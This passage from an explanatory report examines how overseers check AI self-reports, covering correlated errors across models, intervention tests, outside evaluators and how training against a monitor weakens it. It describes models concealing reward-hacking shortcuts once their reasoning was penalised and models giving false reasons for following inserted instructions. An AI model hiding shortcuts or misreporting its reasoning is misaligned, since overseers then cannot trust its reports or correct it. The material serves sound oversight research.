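A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst trio failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. But the trios that failed at all averaged about 416 failures each, which suggests that nearly all the remaining failures came from one shared group of errors that voting can't remove.

Sources can also fail together because some cases are harder. Suppose half of all hidden faults are easy to detect and half are hard, and the self-report and the explainer each miss 10% of the easy faults and 50% of the hard ones. Each still misses 30% overall. Even if their errors are unrelated within each half, both miss the same fault 13% of the time (the average of 1% and 25%), compared with 9% if their errors were fully independent. After two clean reports, the chance of a fault would then be 1.6%, and 96% of the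 faults that both sources missed would be hard ones.

### Language models make similar mistakes

Using an explainer from a different company may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. In a second set, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

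Some of this overlap presumably comes from wrong answers that would tempt anyone. But models from the same developer or with the same basic design matched more often than others. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different developers. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. An overseer can't always tell from models' names how closely related they are.

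With a yes-or-no report, two wrong answers always match, so the useful question is how often both sources are wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that in its simplest form is

*κ* = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*),

where *o* is how often the two models are both right or both wrong, and *e* is how often independent models with the same accuracies would be. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so *e* is 0.82. If they actually match in 91% of cases, *κ* is 0.5, halfway between independence and complete overlap. The full measure also takes account of which wrong answers the models favour and how strongly.

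Goel and colleagues calculated it for 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They also had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The grades correlated with similarity to the grader at 0.84 on average, and the correlation remained after they controlled for the graded model's accuracy. For example, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%, but Qwen2.5-72B marked 67% of Llama's written answers as correct and 71% of those from Qwen2.5-7B, its smaller relative.

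The overseer's situation is similar to that of a grader with no answer key. Such a grader tends to approve the errors it would have made itself, and an explainer may likewise accept a self-report that contains a misconception they share.

But neither study shows this for explanations. Both mainly used questions with known answers, and both tested models from 2025 or earlier. Goel and colleagues point out that their results are correlations, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities. The similarity trend seems more likely to have continued than reversed, but that is a guess.

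The overseer could also ask the same model again in different words, but results on computer code suggest that this adds little independence. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used majority votes to combine programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Voting among five programs improved reliability by 44% of what would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and by less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more than the wording of the prompt or the programming language.

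### What a self-report and an explainer can share

Two accounts of a model can contain the same errors for at least six reasons. One is that they may come from models with the same starting weights, which therefore lack the same concepts. Another is that they may come from models trained on much of the same text. The self-reporting model and the explainer could then share mistaken theories, much as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects and observers did.

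Labels are another shared source of error, because a self-reporting model and an explainer trained on the same descriptions can both learn any consistent mistakes in them. The visible text can also mislead both. Suppose a model writes a tidy rationale for its answer but leaves out the hint that determined the answer. If the model rereads its rationale and an outside monitor reads the transcript, both will probably conclude that the rationale is true.

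Reward can create a shared habit, such as denying anything that sounds harmful. A single operator may also choose the questions, the alarm threshold and the cases to examine, so a fault nobody on the team has thought of escapes every check.

The table rates how much each of four checks has in common with the target's self-report. The ratings follow from how the checks work, and most of these ratings are not based on measurements.

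| What the accounts may share | Fine-tuned copy of the target | Model from another family | Linear probe | Input-removal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | High | Low | Medium | Low |
| Training data | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Labels | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Visible text | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Reward | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Operator | High | Medium | High | Low |

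The label ratings for the copy and the other model assume that both learned from the same explanations as the self-reporting model. A probe has almost no knowledge of its own, but it reads the target's activations, so it can't find a concept that the target doesn't represent. The probe's labels are a risk if another model wrote them. For a commercial model, the developer usually has to run the probe.

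The input-removal test scores best because it relies on measurement rather than opinion. It runs the target's own weights, but only to see what the target does. Its weakness is that someone has to choose which part of the input to remove, normally from the same visible text that everyone else has read.

Adding up the ratings would be a mistake, because a single shared weakness can make two accounts fail in the same way. If two monitors from rival companies both rely on the transcript, they will both miss a motive that leaves no trace in it, even if they have nothing else in common.

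### Accuracy against independence

The fine-tuned copy does worst in the table, yet it is often the most accurate explainer. Li and colleagues found that explainers with activations closer to the target's generally describe it more accurately. But the things that make an explainer similar to the target, such as shared weights and training data, would also lead it to make the same errors. An overseer who picks the most accurate explainer may therefore pick the one that adds least to the self-report.

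Researchers have directly measured only the first half of this trade-off. Li and colleagues did not check whether the closer explainers also made the same errors as the target's self-reports. The second half is a plausible inference from results on exam questions and computer code, where related models do share more errors, but nobody knows how large the effect is for explanations.

An explainer that misses fewer faults can still be the worse second source if it often repeats the self-report. In the example of 1,000 models, suppose the overseer already has a clean self-report. A close explainer misses 20% of faults when it judges for itself, but it sometimes repeats the self-report instead. A distant explainer is independent and misses 40%. Both give false alarms on 5% of sound models when they judge for themselves. If the close explainer repeats the self-report half the time, a clean report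 from it leaves a 2.1% chance of a fault, compared with 1.5% for a clean report from the distant explainer. The close explainer is the better second source only if it repeats the self-report less than about 26% of the time.

An overseer with no self-report should prefer the close explainer, since it has no self-report to repeat. The choice depends on what evidence the overseer already has, which is one reason ranking explainers by accuracy can mislead.

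Overseers can measure shared errors. Nogueira and colleagues count the tests that two programs both fail and compare that count with *F*₁*F*₂/*T*, the number expected if the failures were independent, where *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the numbers of tests each program fails and *T* is the total number of tests. The same calculation works for models with planted faults. When a self-report and an explainer each miss 30 of 100 faults, they would be expected to miss 9 of the same faults if they were independent, and about 19 or 20 if the explainer repeated the self-report half the time.

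That is enough to tell the two apart most of the time with 100 models. With the 56 models in AuditBench, the predictions are 5 and 11, and chance variation could easily hide the difference. More joint misses than expected wouldn't prove that one source follows the other, because faults that are hard to find also produce them. The cause hardly matters for the overseer's calculation, since joint misses reduce the value of agreement either way. A bigger concern is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, in which case the test would underestimate the problem.

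### When variety does not help

The argument so far favours getting each new report from a different kind of source. Scientists generally think this way too, but the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that this reasoning isn't always right.

They consider an investigator who doesn't know whether an instrument is reliable. A reliable instrument always reports the truth, and an unreliable one reports at random. Two positive reports from the same instrument are evidence both for the hypothesis and that the instrument is reliable, because a random one would be less likely to give the same result twice. Single reports from two instruments don't provide evidence of reliability in the same way.

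Let *ρ* be the chance that an instrument is reliable and *a* the chance that an unreliable one gives a positive report. Two positive reports from one instrument multiply the odds of the hypothesis by

1 + *ρ* / ((1 − *ρ*)*a*²),

and one positive report from each of two separate instruments multiplies them by

(1 + *ρ* / ((1 − *ρ*)*a*))².

The single instrument does better when *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*a* is below one half, which means a positive report would be unlikely even if the hypothesis were true.

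Many tools for finding hidden faults fit that description. Suppose an explainer has a 20% chance of being reliable and otherwise raises an alarm at random 10% of the time. Two alarms from the same explainer multiply the odds of a fault by 26, which raises a 10% chance of a fault to 74%. Two alarms from different explainers multiply the odds by about 12, which raises the same 10% chance to 58%.

The advice reverses for clean reports, where a second report is more informative if it comes from a different explainer. The unreliable explainer gives a clean report 90% of the time, so two in a row from the same explainer are little evidence of whether that explainer works. Two clean reports from the same explainer lower the chance of a fault from 10% to 7.8%, while two from different explainers lower it to 6.4%.

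The calculation also assumes that an unreliable explainer's errors are independent from one run to the next, but language models often repeat the same errors. If the explainer would always raise the same false alarm about a given model, a second alarm adds no evidence, and the chance of a fault stays at 28%, as it was after the first. Repeating a check is therefore a good way to rule out random noise after an alarm, but it does little to rule out a consistent mistake or to make a clean report more reassuring.

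### How training destroys independence

Two accounts that start out independent may not stay that way. If a developer rewards a model for matching the explainer and the model learns to copy the explainer's errors, the chance of a fault after two clean reports in the earlier example rises from 1.1% to 3.4%. The agreement rate also rises, from 87% to 100%, so the change would look like progress to anyone tracking only agreement.

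Google had a related problem by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or getting a good score without properly doing the task, reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

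Open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61% over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relied on the reasoning would have thought the model was improving while it was getting worse.

This was a small run, separate from any production model. But in a similar run where Google hid the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty likely caused the silence in the first run.

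Assume that the model never mentions a shortcut it didn't take. At the start of training, reasoning that mentioned no shortcut then cut the odds that the model had taken one to about 11% of what they were before the overseer read it. By the end of training, it cut them only to about 36%. The reasoning was still informative, but an overseer who kept using the old figure would have underestimated the odds of a shortcut by a factor of about three.

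A penalty like this also undermines other checks that read the same text. Training removes the shortcuts, or the mentions of shortcuts, that the scorer detects and leaves the rest. A monitor with similar blind spots will then miss much of what remains, even if nobody trained the model against that monitor.

Developers should therefore avoid training a model on any source they intend to use as a check on it. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The same principle applies to probes and activation verbalisers. A developer who rewards a model for a low score on a deception probe may get a more honest model, or one whose deception the probe no longer detects, and can't use the probe to tell which.

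The rule has a drawback, because the best detector of a fault is often also the best available training signal. A developer who finds deception with a probe can't train the model to lower the probe's score and still trust the probe. They have to find the cause some other way, for example by examining the training data, or stop using the probe as a check and build another.

Most models explain themselves badly until developers train them to do it, so a ban on training self-reports would leave little worth checking. A developer can instead train self-reports on one set of evidence and check them against another. For example, it could train on the results of deleting hints and check with probes whose scores it never uses in training. The developer then can't use the held-out evidence to improve the self-reports, which is a drawback when good labels are scarce.

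Li and colleagues suggest rewarding consistency between a model's behaviour and its explanations, and even training the behaviour to match the explanation. This might make models easier to understand. But consistency in the situations used for training would no longer be much evidence that the model is consistent in other situations, since it has learned to be consistent in the ones where its consistency was measured.

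Keeping a check out of the reward isn't quite enough either. Suppose a developer runs an explainer after training, gets an alarm, adjusts the training and tries again until the explainer finds nothing. If the adjustments leave the fault in place and only change whether the explainer detects it, a faulty model that passes 30% of the time has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. If the chance of a fault was 10% beforehand, a clean result within five attempts lowers it only to about 8.5%, compared with 3.4% for a clean result on a single attempt. Developers who want others to rely on a check should therefore disclose how many times they ran it and what they changed between runs.

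### Who runs the check

A company can follow all this advice and still have one team that trains the model, picks the explainer, sets the alarm threshold and decides what to publish. Outside evaluators reduce that overlap, but they need the company's cooperation to examine a model's internals. In autumn 2026, two leading companies set out terms for such cooperation.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

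OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

These limits matter most to people outside the companies, who may see only what the evaluators publish. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a hidden fault, and an evaluator finds 70% of such faults and raises a false alarm about 5% of sound models. Suppose also that half of the adverse findings are not published by the time the public has to decide whether to trust the model. The public would then see no bad news for 65% of faulty models and 97.5% of sound ones. Seeing no bad news would lower the chance of a fault from 10% to 6.9%, whereas a full report with no adverse findings would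 lower it to 3.4%. There is no evidence that either company holds back findings on anything like this scale, but the example shows why a statement that nothing was redacted or delayed would be useful.

Outside evaluators may also share errors with one another and with the companies. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect its assessments of both companies' models. Evaluators and developers also do research together. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, although it attributes its broader judgements to the Apollo authors alone. Such collaboration probably makes the evaluators more competent, but it also spreads the same ideas about which faults to look for.

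Some checks, such as input-removal tests, don't need the developer's agreement. Anyone with a chat account can run one and publish the result, but only if the developer has released the model.

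## Testing both accounts with interventions and behaviour

Suppose a model's self-report is that a hint did not affect its answer, but an external explainer indicates that it did. Deleting the hint tests both accounts, since the answer should stay the same if the self-report is correct and change if the explainer is correct. The overseer therefore doesn't have to decide beforehand which source to trust.

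Because a model's answers can vary from run to run, the prediction needs numbers. Suppose a model picks A in 28 of 30 runs with the hint and in 24 of 30 without it. A gap of that size could easily be chance. *Would this change your answer?* counts an edit as changing a behaviour only if it moves the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference only if it moves the rate by at most 15. It leaves out everything in between. An overseer could choose other limits, but should choose them before the test, since afterwards it's easy to find limits that suit either account.

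### Four ways to intervene

Suppose a question ends with "Hint: A", and the model answers A and then denies that the hint affected it.

| Intervention | What the overseer does | If the denial is true | If the denial is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input removal | Deletes the hint and reruns the model | The answer stays at A | The answer changes |
| Activation patching | Replaces the activations at the hint with those from a run with "Hint: C" | The answer stays at A | The answer moves towards C |
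| Ablation | Silences the components that carry the hint, for example by setting their output to zero | The answer stays at A | The answer changes, unless other components make up for the loss |
| Steering | Adds or subtracts the direction that represents "the hint favours A", at several strengths | The probability of A barely moves at ordinary strengths | The probability of A rises and falls with the strength |

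Deleting the hint is the most direct test of the denial, because the denial is about the hint and the overseer changes nothing else. Ablation and steering require the overseer to find the right components or direction first. If the overseer silences the wrong component, an unchanged answer provides no evidence about whether the hint mattered. But ablation and steering can show where in the network the hint has its effect, which deletion can't.

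An overseer who can see the model's probabilities can also catch weaker effects. If deleting the hint lowers the probability of A from 0.95 to 0.70, the model will usually still answer A, but the hint did contribute.

### Four checks on a self-report

Barez and colleagues propose four procedures for validating self-reports. The most important is causal consistency, which means that interventions should have the effects the report implies. If a model says it used a hint, deleting the hint should change the answer, and replacing "Hint: A" with "Hint: C" should often produce C. If deleting the hint changes the answer but the answer never matches a new hint, the original hint may simply have distracted the model.

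The report should also agree with the results of other methods. Barez and colleagues suggest checking whether probes can find the information the model says it used, whether steering the matching autoencoder features has the expected effect, and whether the model's description fits its circuit, the set of connected components that produces the behaviour. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, but if steering the hint's feature changes the answer, that supports the claim that the model used the hint.

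Rewording the question tests whether a model's self-report is stable. An overseer can ask "Did the hint change your answer?" and, separately, "Would you have given the same answer without the hint?" A model that says yes to both is contradicting itself. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to confirm whatever hypothesis a question suggests, so it helps to word the question both ways. They also recommend repeating the question at low temperature and comparing explanations of similar cases.

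But a stable report can still be useless. *Would this change your answer?* showed models posts about personal disputes, along with the user's opinion of who was at fault, and asked whether removing the opinion would change the model's verdict. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B always answered no, although the correct answer was yes for half of each model's items.

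The remaining procedure is to check calibration: of the reports to which a model attaches 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. A model's confidence can also carry information that its yes-or-no answers leave out. After training, Qwen3.5-397B identified only 11% of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its verdict, with no false alarms. Its probabilities ranked the cases better than these answers suggest, so an overseer could have caught more by lowering the threshold for a yes. Measuring calibration still requires deletion results, or something equally reliable, to establish which reports are right.

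### Asking models whether someone altered them

In a hint test, a model can give the right explanation just by rereading the prompt. Emilio Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, published in August 2026, avoids this by changing the model's activations instead of the text. Lindsey's concept injection did the same, but critics objected that models might only be detecting that something was unusual. Ferrara designed his controls to address such objections.

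His software gives a model an ordinary test question and alters part of its computation, for instance by zeroing some activations or replacing them with others. It then asks the model whether its computation changed and how sure it is. The answers have to beat these comparisons:

- In sham runs, the software asks the same questions but alters nothing. A model that always reports a change gets no credit.
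- Impact-matched random changes disturb the model's next-word probabilities about as much as the real alteration does. Random changes of the same size usually do less damage, so without this matching a model could seem to recognise a specific alteration when it was only reacting to a bigger disturbance.
- A text-only observer, an unaltered copy of the model, sees only the visible text. If the observer can work out that something changed, the altered model may have worked it out in the same way.

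Ferrara measures how well reports separate altered runs from shams with AUROC and with *d*′ ("d-prime"), a standard measure from research on human perception. If *H* is the share of altered runs in which the model reports a change, and *F* is the share of sham runs in which it does, then

*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A model that reports a change in 84% of altered runs and 16% of shams therefore has a *d*′ of about 2. One that reports a change in 95% of both has a *d*′ of 0.

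Ferrara made over 78,000 measurements on eight models from seven families, and no model's reports separated altered runs from shams better than chance. The most precise figure is an AUROC of 0.5007, from 11,216 pairs of runs on two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. He puts any advantage these two models have over guessing below 0.15 percentage points of AUROC. The 508 usable pairs from the main test of all eight models gave a *d*′ of 0.00, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.043.

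The untrained models failed to report alterations even though their activations contained the information needed to detect them. A linear probe distinguished altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B, on 48 examples it hadn't trained on. Probes at later layers made no errors on the same number of examples. Ferrara also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report one kind of alteration, using 400 random directions. It made no mistakes on 100 new directions and 100 shams, for an AUROC of nearly 1.0 and a *d*′ of 5.15. A perfect score would make *d*′ infinite, so he used a standard correction. The test could therefore detect a model that reports alterations.

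In the eight-model test, the untrained model Qwen2.5-7B answered "no change" in every scorable run, altered or sham, but its average confidence was lower in the altered runs (0.62) than in the shams (0.86). Its confidence separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647. That is too low for a dependable alarm, and Ferrara singled out this result because it was the largest of eight. Still, an overseer who recorded only the yes-or-no answers would have missed the difference.

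Several controls fell short of the plan. The random changes matched the real ones in impact only for Qwen2.5-7B. For Mistral-7B they were about 40% more disruptive, and for the other six models Ferrara matched them only in size. He also used the weakest of the three observers he had designed, and in the main test it saw only the task question, because the models hadn't yet written an answer. Stronger controls wouldn't have changed the result, though, since no model beat even the sham runs.

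The narrow range of models and alterations is a bigger limitation. The largest model had about 15 billion weights, so the result may not apply to leading commercial models. Most of the eight models were also tested with alterations at only one layer and one strength. Zeroed activations and random directions have no particular meaning, so a model that can't detect them might still be able to report that a hint influenced it, which is closer to what overseers usually want to know.

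### Editing real conversations

Planted hints and altered activations are convenient because the experimenter knows the cause, but most odd behaviour has no planted cause. *Would this change your answer?* introduced CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, to find causes in ordinary conversations. It works in four steps:

1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times.
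2. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An AI investigator proposes causes, edits the prompt to test them and measures how the behaviour's rate changes. It runs about 10 to 15 such experiments.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

In the case of the misread code, Gemma-3-27B usually gave a function's range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11 until the investigator replaced the names "max" and "min". That edit could have worked by accident, so the investigator tried other names. "Upper" and "lower" also caused the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" didn't. These results support the broader explanation that Gemma relied on names suggesting a range instead of following the arithmetic. An investigation costs about $1.90.

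The explanation may still be incomplete, so the experimenters scored only the measured effects of the edits. They used these effects to test whether tools that read activations help a capable model predict what an edit will do. The model read the transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 points. In some conditions it could also use one of three tools. The table shows AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

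| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini worse. The tools usually described both the feature in the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The experimenters examined natural language autoencoder output for 479 edits that changed the behaviour, and found the cause explicitly stated for only three.

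In one case, a user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default setting would make no difference.

The same kinds of tool had helped auditors find planted behaviours. According to the paper, this is because fine-tuning a model on a narrow secret adds a concept to its activations that appears nowhere in the text, so an auditor can notice it. The cause of a natural behaviour, however, is usually already in the prompt, among many other things that the activations also represent.

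Tools might still be useful for suggesting causes that nobody has thought of. To test this, the experimenters described four behaviours that natural language autoencoders had helped explain, including the Russian replies to English prompts, and asked two older Claude models to guess the causes. For every behaviour, each model included the published cause in its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. If causes are that easy to guess, the harder task is to find out which guess is right. However, someone had already noticed and described these behaviours, and a tool may be more useful before then.

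The paper acknowledges that the comparison is also somewhat artificial. The tools could only read activations, because a predictor that could edit the prompt would be able to get the answer that way. Overseers need such tools most when no edit can settle the question, and the result is only indirect evidence about those cases.

### Editing the model's own reasoning

An overseer can edit a model's written reasoning as well as its prompt. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They used 50 requests for which the models almost always included one particular item, such as Einstein in a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a sentence into the model's private reasoning telling it to avoid that item, and the model continued as if it had written the sentence itself.

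Some of the inserted sentences gave a plausible reason, for example that pseudo-scientific groups had exploited Einstein's name. Others were extreme and declared a hatred of humans. The researchers then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein.

| Model | Included the item normally | Included it after a plausible insertion | Included it after an extreme insertion | Disclosed the plausible reason | Disclosed the extreme reason |
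|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The models mostly followed the inserted reasoning but usually gave a different explanation when asked, such as that Einstein overshadowed other scientists who also deserved a mention. The exception was Qwen3-235B when the inserted reasons were plausible.

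The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low because they appear to cover all answers, including those that kept the item and so had no omission to explain. DeepSeek-R1 left the item out after 56.4% of plausible insertions. If all its disclosures came from these cases, it disclosed the reason for about 63% of its omissions rather than 35.3%. The same correction raises its rate for extreme reasons only to about 7%, so the main finding still holds.

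Hao and colleagues interpret the false explanations as concealment, partly because activation directions associated with flattery and deception were strongly active at the time. That suggests the explanations weren't random errors, but an active direction doesn't necessarily cause what the model writes. The models had also learned to give users acceptable reasons, which a declared hatred of humans is not. In either case, someone who relied on the follow-up question would usually have missed the inserted sentence, which was visible in the reasoning.

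### Components that make up for each other

Interventions can mislead too. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer, which moves information between words, another layer increased its effect and partly compensated for the loss. An overseer who disables a component and sees little change may wrongly conclude that the component didn't matter.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a way to measure the compensation. Suppose a component adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2. The rest of the network has then made up for

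−0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3,

and the test has missed more than half of the component's contribution.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for this than the network detecting and repairing damage. The researchers studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Many later components counteracted these neurons even in normal operation. Weakening the main neurons' signal also weakened this counteraction, which looks like repair.

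They express this as a straight line. Let *λ* be the strength of the main signal, with 1 as its normal value, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal of the opposite verdict. A later component contributes

*E*(*λ*) = *a* + *γλ*

to the verdict, where *a* is its contribution when the main signal is absent and *γ* is its response to that signal. If *γ* is negative, the component is a counterweight. Suppose the main signal adds 2.0 to the verdict and a counterweight has *a* = 0.2 and *γ* = −0.8. The counterweight normally contributes −0.6. With the signal gone, it contributes 0.2, so removing a signal worth 2.0 lowers the total by only 1.2.

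Of the 81 later components that Ahmad and colleagues could test, 68 responded measurably to the main signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between. The researchers chose components that favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. The fitted lines also hold only within the signal's natural range. Still, the result gives overseers a practical reason to vary the strength of an intervention instead of only switching a component off.

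Deleting a hint from the prompt mostly avoids this problem, because the model is intact and the prompt is an ordinary one. Whatever the model's components then do is part of how it would have answered without the hint.

### Unnatural internal states

Changing activations can also put a model into a state that no ordinary text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that common methods often do this, and noted that some experiments multiply a feature's strength by up to 15. Some of these departures are harmless, but others may produce the expected answer through a mechanism the model never normally uses, which would lead the overseer to the wrong conclusion about how the model works.

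In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether anyone can tell the difference. They added hidden pathways to four models and made sure these stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt. By switching the pathways off, they could identify exactly which of 1.4 million interventions had depended on them.

Measuring how far the altered activations were from natural ones failed to identify the misleading successes. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing. Interventions that succeeded through a hidden pathway tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than the other interventions did.

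A better check, used by Liu and Chen, reruns each intervention while holding neurons later in the network within the ranges seen in ordinary runs that gave the same answer. If the answer lost its support, it had depended on unusual activity. The check reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models, and a more elaborate version of the check helped only in some cases.

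Nobody knows how often this happens in models without planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% in one grammar task, but only when the researchers kept the intervention from using the directions that carry the genuine signal. These counts leave out pathways that keep every neuron within its usual range.

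A well-chosen comparison can provide some reassurance that a patch does more than disturb the model. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes patches at two neighbouring positions in Gemma 3. At both positions, the activations were almost identical to normal ones, with a similarity of 0.999. Patching one restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching the other restored none. If disturbance alone explained the result, both patches should have had an effect.

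### Correct reports without inside knowledge

Suppose a model reports that a hint affected its answer, and the answer changes when researchers delete the hint. The report is correct, but the model may have inferred it from the match between the hint and the answer. To find out whether the report depends on the process that produced the answer, researchers have to examine the computation that produced the report.

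Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, began multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, always a wrong one. In three models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, the models mentioned the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases. A model might still use the expert's opinion when composing an explanation that never mentions the expert, and the transcript can't show whether it did.

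Researchers usually offer three kinds of internal evidence that a model uses a piece of information. Eftekharizadeh found a promising result of each kind, then ran a control that kept the procedure but removed what was specific to the expert's choice.

| Evidence that the explanation uses the expert's choice | Promising result | What the control found |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | Selected components had 2.42 times the effect of random ones | The ratio was 1.85 on other questions, below the required 2.0 |
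| Patching in activations from the answer changes the explanation | A change of 0.194 | Activations from a run where the expert chose another option caused a change of 0.189 |
| Removing a direction that identifies the expert's choice changes the explanation | In Llama-3.2-3B, 0.28% of the effect of changing the expert's choice | A direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of this |

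The patching result shows why such controls matter. Almost any activations from a similar run would have produced the same change of 0.194, so the change alone does not show that the explanation used the expert's choice. In Llama-3.2-3B, a control using a random direction of typical shape would not have exposed the problem with the third result, because the fitted direction clearly outperformed it. Only the control with scrambled labels showed that the fitting procedure produced most of the effect.

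A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed one test. But the change to its activations was about three times as large as in one control and twelve times as large as in the other, which might explain why it passed. Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes only that the experiments don't establish that explanations use the expert's choice. Explanations might still use it through a route that none of the tests examined.

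Simpler settings can provide positive evidence of a shared cause. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, models trained only on decisions learned to report their preferences accurately, and disabling layers helped show where preference and report overlapped.

An overseer who wants to know about one hint may not care how the model arrived at a correct report. But it matters when the overseer wants to rely on reports that nobody can check. A model that guesses from the prompt will probably guess wrong when the true cause isn't visible there, even if it has passed every deletion test.

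### Evidence that convinces other people

Tests also have to persuade people who didn't run them. Suppose a probe for deception gives high scores, or a tool translates a model's activations into a malicious plan, but nobody can point to anything harmful the model has done. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that a company is unlikely to respond by withdrawing the model or spending much more on safety, even if the method has good support. Those actions would be costly, and most decision-makers can't judge the method for themselves.

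Internal evidence can still lead investigators to an input on which the model does something plainly wrong, or support one interpretation of a harmful act over another. Staff who believe the evidence can also take less demanding precautions. But Redwood Research warns against searching too hard for bad behaviour, because with enough effort someone might make any model look misaligned.

The argument is a prediction about people, and Redwood Research offers no experiment to support it. The prediction seems plausible for current tools, given how often their output is wrong, but it doesn't make internal evidence less accurate. A probe might correctly identify a dangerous model and still fail to convince anyone, which would be a good reason to look for behaviour that confirms the probe's result.

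Behaviour that depends on a rare trigger can be hard to find. If a model passes *n* random tests without a failure, the overseer can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be close to one in a thousand. This bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the trigger is a phrase that no test contains, more tests of the same kind won't reveal the behaviour. CHIVE can also miss rare behaviours, since it investigates only those that occur in at least 30% of answers to a prompt.

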